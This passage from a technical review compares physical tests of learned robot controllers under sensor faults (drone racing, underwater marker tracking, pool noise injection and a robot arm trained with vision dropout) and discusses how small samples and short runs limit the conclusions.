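The interference occurred mainly during strong acceleration, so how often the camera failed depended on how the policy flew. A gentler policy would have had fewer corrupted images and more time to recover from them. A simulator that drops images at random, whatever the drone is doing, would not reproduce this connection.

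Bahnam and colleagues tried policies with different balances of speed and safety. The most reliable, M23, flew the two laps in about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). With so few flights, its long-run success rate could plausibly be between about 76% and 95%. They attribute most mishaps to hardware or to software still in development.

Bahnam and colleagues also ran each policy 100 times in simulation with physical properties varied by 30%. Simulated completion times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted the real ones less well. All the policies succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated runs, but M17 succeeded in only five of its seven real flights. They explain that their simulator does not accurately model the errors in the vision-based estimate, and that these errors caused some of the real crashes. M23's real success rate was close to its simulated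 one, but this may be a coincidence, because its simulated crashes came from varied physics and its real ones mostly from faults in a system under development.

Swift's developers added estimation errors to training, while MonoRace's developers tried to remove them before they reached the policy. It is unclear from the results which approach works better, because the drones, sensors and tracks all differed.

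### AquaOrbit: losing sight of a target under water

Yao and colleagues' underwater robot circles a printed marker and keeps its camera pointed at it. The robot loses the marker when something blocks the view, the detection software fails or the marker leaves the frame. This visual fault resembles the loss of a Doppler velocity log (DVL) in that the readings stop for seconds at a time and the program detects that they have stopped.

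The policy receives a flag that indicates whether the camera has detected the marker. When the camera loses the marker, the program stores four reference values: the robot's current depth and roll, and the heading and pitch that point the camera towards the marker's last known position. The policy then receives the robot's deviation from each reference as an extra input. During training, the reward also switches from one for following the orbit to one for holding these four references and not moving up or down.

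There is no reference for horizontal position because no sensor on the robot measures it. The policy also receives no velocity estimate, so it has no direct measure of sideways movement while the camera is blind. Yao and colleagues accept that the robot may coast a short distance. This does little harm in a pond, but a current at sea could carry the robot away even while it held its depth and heading.

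Training introduced detection losses gradually. The marker stood still for the first 1,000 rounds and began to move over the next 1,000. The simulator then began interrupting the detections. Over 500 rounds, the chance of an interruption starting rose from zero to 0.0025 per step, and the maximum length rose to 280 frames. If the lengths were spread evenly between 15 and 280 frames, the policy was without the marker about 27% of the time by the end. Because the policy receives the detection flag, training with this many losses need not make it rely less on the camera when the marker is visible.

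Yao and colleagues first tested the policy in Gazebo, a simulator with a different physics engine. They added 3 mm of noise to the marker's position, a delay of 35 milliseconds, random failures in 5% of frames, and longer interruptions that lasted 1–5 seconds when the marker stood still and 1–3 seconds when it moved. They compared the policy with a conventional PID controller, which responds to an error, its sum over time and its rate of change. They tested both controllers with and without a method for handling lost detections. The table gives the results of 20 attempts in each condition.

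| Controller | Completed, marker still | Completed, marker moving | Camera pointing error, marker moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, last reading held | 12 | 5 | 10.5° |
| PID with hand-written recovery | 20 | 18 | 9.6° |
| Policy without recovery, last reading held | 18 | 9 | 9.8° |
| Policy with recovery | 20 | 20 | 5.2° |

The difference between 9 and 20 successes is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. The policy without recovery had never trained with interruptions and had no recovery reward. Its software also repeated the last detection during a loss, which turned the loss into a freeze. Yao and colleagues observed that both controllers without recovery failed much more often when an interruption lasted longer than about two seconds. The controllers kept steering by the old position, then made large, abrupt corrections when the marker reappeared. The position-holding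 model predicts similar behaviour, since a frozen error keeps pushing a vehicle in one direction.

The hand-written recovery worked almost as well as the learned one. It held depth and orientation and stopped following the orbit until the marker returned, which raised the conventional controller from 5 successes to 18. The remaining difference between 18 and 20 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from treating a lost reading as lost, whether the response is hand-written or learned. The learned policy pointed the camera more accurately but followed the path no better than the conventional controller with recovery.

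### AquaOrbit in the pond

Yao and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a 16 kg robot in a pond 5 m long, 3 m wide and 1.8 m deep. The robot completed 29 of 35 attempts over four tasks, including five of the six in which they blocked the camera by hand.

In one run, the experimenters held a board in front of the camera for 8 seconds and later for 5 seconds. The robot's heading hardly changed, and its pitch and roll stayed within 2°. The robot also lost the marker twice by turning too far, and found it again within 2.5 seconds each time.

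The 8-second loss was probably much longer than any interruption in training. The policy's inputs include a change in rotation rate over 15 frames, or 0.15 seconds, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, the longest interruption in training lasted 2.8 seconds. The policy seems to have handled a longer version of a fault it was trained on, perhaps because holding depth and orientation requires the same commands after eight seconds as after two. The robot's depth sensor and IMU kept working throughout. A policy that had to estimate its velocity during the gap would have had a harder task.

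Some failures in the pond began when the robot touched the floor near the bottom of two of the paths, pitched sharply and lost sight of the marker. Attempts to follow a moving marker ended twice, once when the marker approached too quickly and once when it fell off its mount. Yao and colleagues did not run the policy without recovery in the pond, so the comparison of 20 successes with 9 comes only from simulation. They also had no independent measurement of the robot's path and reconstructed it from the robot's IMU and camera.

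### FinsSim: noise added in a pool

In *FinsSim*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the input of a learned underwater controller during a pool test. FinsSim is a set of tools for training underwater robots in simulation and then running them in a pool. A camera above the water tracks two markers on the robot, a pressure sensor measures depth, an IMU measures roll and pitch, and a Kalman filter combines the readings. In a test, the camera method located submerged markers at known positions to within about 0.7 cm.

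The robot had to reach and hold eight set positions, with 60 seconds for each. An attempt succeeded if the robot stayed within 10 cm of its target on every axis and within 10° of the target heading for 10 continuous seconds. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with three models of water forces: a standard set of equations fitted to the real robot, a model computed from the robot's shape, and a simplified model. They trained each policy with and without domain randomization. All the results in the table come from the pool. The researchers used simulation only to train the policies and, separately, to check the water models.

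| Policy or change | Position error | Heading error | Targets held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.08 m | 6.5° | 7 of 8 |
| Fitted model, randomized | 0.09 m | 5.4° | 7 of 8 |
| Fitted model, noise added to input | 0.66 m | 13.5° | 2 of 8 |
| Fitted model, Kalman filter bypassed | 0.07 m | 13.5° | 7 of 8 |
| Shape model | 0.75 m | 12.2° | 0 of 8 |
| Shape model, randomized | 0.20 m | 8.6° | 0 of 8 |
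| Simplified model | 0.60 m | 23.4° | 0 of 8 |
| Simplified model, randomized | 0.61 m | 5.5° | 0 of 8 |
| PID controller | 0.18 m | 44.1° | 0 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise after the Kalman filter, so the filter could not reduce it. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm on each position axis and 10° in heading. Success fell from seven targets to two, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

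The robot's 66 cm position error is surprising, because the combined noise on the three position axes has a typical length of 8.7 cm. In the position-holding model, white noise moves the vehicle by less than the size of the noise unless the gain is very high. To amplify noise this much, the gain would have to be about 1.97, almost at the limit of 2 where the vehicle becomes unstable. The vertical error stayed below 8 cm, so nearly all of the additional error was horizontal. The heading noise may have contributed, since a robot needs its heading to turn a horizontal error into the correct thruster commands. The network may also have responded unevenly to noise in different directions, which can produce a steady offset. Zhang and colleagues did not test the position noise and heading noise separately.

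Zhang and colleagues' result seems to contradict the simulations of Shafer and Gal, in which white noise made almost no difference to an underwater policy. One likely reason is that Shafer and Gal added 0.006° of noise in orientation, while Zhang and colleagues added 10° in heading. The tolerances also differed, and Shafer and Gal's vehicle only had to come within 1.9 m of its goal to earn its reward. White noise is therefore not always harmless. The pool test did not include a bias, so it does not show whether a bias of the same size would do more damage on a physical robot.

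Domain randomization had mixed effects. With the fitted model, it made the robot slightly less accurate in position and slightly more accurate in heading, and the typical time to settle rose from 20 to 37 seconds. With the shape model, it reduced the position error by almost three quarters, but the robot still held none of its targets. In a separate pool task, randomization reduced the average horizontal error by 37–69% on all four paths the robot followed, but the largest errors hardly changed on two of them.

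Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the water model, the task and the random seed used in training. They list physical quantities for randomization, such as mass, drag and thruster strength, so the mixed result does not apply directly to randomized sensor errors. It does agree with the drag experiment of Roche and colleagues, in which random variation could not make up for a model of the wrong form.

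### A robot arm that loses its cameras

A physical test with robot arms comes closer to a controlled comparison of training with and without signal loss. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed robot for six tasks, including standing up a bottle and folding a towel. The robot's policy learned from 100 human demonstrations of each task. The policy receives images from three cameras, a written instruction, and the currents in the arms' motors, which indicate how hard the arms are pushing. It produces commands in batches.

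The software imitated a lost camera connection by blanking out all three cameras for a random 10% of the batches. An ordinary policy completed 14 of 30 attempts with working cameras but only 2 of 30 with this fault. A single bad batch can make the arm drop what it is holding, and if an attempt took 20 batches, 88% of attempts would include at least one loss.

Shikada and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the policy depend less on vision. The network's attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to the output, so adding them up separately for vision, motor currents and language gives a rough share for each. After every training step, the program removes the input with the largest share from some of the next step's examples. It also adds a small reward for keeping the three shares equal. The removal rate rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends.

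| Training method | Working cameras | Cameras lost for 10% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Largest input removed | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random input removed | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The targeted method's total number of successes did not change when the cameras failed, but its results on individual tasks did. Successes at unplugging a cable rose from three to five, probably by chance, since each task had only five attempts. The policy never closed a zipper, even with working cameras, whereas the ordinary policy did so three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may have made precise grasping harder.

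Training that removed a random input led to much worse performance than ordinary training, even with no fault present. This is evidence from physical tests that training with missing sensors can harm normal performance. It does not prove that choosing the largest input to remove prevents the harm, because the random method also lacked the reward for equal shares. That reward had balanced the shares before the program began removing inputs, so it may account for much of the benefit.

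The test used an arm rather than a vehicle, and the sensor losses were brief, independent and limited to vision. The policy could still use motor currents and what the cameras recorded before and after each gap. A vehicle in open water has fewer substitutes for its Doppler velocity log (DVL), so training it to rely less on the DVL could leave it with little other information to steer by.

### Small samples, short runs and no acoustic faults

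The table compares the conditions of the five tests.

| Test | Typical length | Fault | Origin of the fault | Practised in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | About 17 seconds | Drift in position, velocity and orientation | Fast flight | Yes |
| MonoRace | 17–23 seconds | Saturation, corrupted images | Fast flight, interference | No, handled by the estimator |
| AquaOrbit | A few minutes | Lost sight of target | Board held by hand, robot's motion | Yes, but for shorter periods |
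| FinsSim | 60 seconds | White noise | Added in software | None described |
| Robot arm | Up to 3,000 commands | Lost vision | Added in software | Only with the targeted and random methods |

With so few attempts, these tests can reveal only large effects. A sensor fault that lowers a controller's success rate from 90% to 80% doubles its failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 attempts with the fault and 200 without it. The underwater tests had 6 to 11 attempts per condition in the pond and 8 in the pool.

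The runs were also too short for slow faults to develop. A DVL drift of 0.001 m/s per second causes a position error of about 180 m in ten minutes but less than 2 m in a one-minute pool test, so a controller could pass any of these tests without being able to handle such a drift.

Testing in halls and pools also let these vehicles correct their position often, which a submerged vehicle at sea usually cannot do. Swift and MonoRace had gates at known positions, AquaOrbit had a marker that usually came back into view, and the robot in the FinsSim pool had a camera overhead.

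No one appears to have published a sea trial yet in which researchers deliberately injected DVL or acoustic-positioning faults into a learned controller. Roche and colleagues ran a learned policy at sea to test whether it would work outside the simulator, not how it would respond to a failing sensor.
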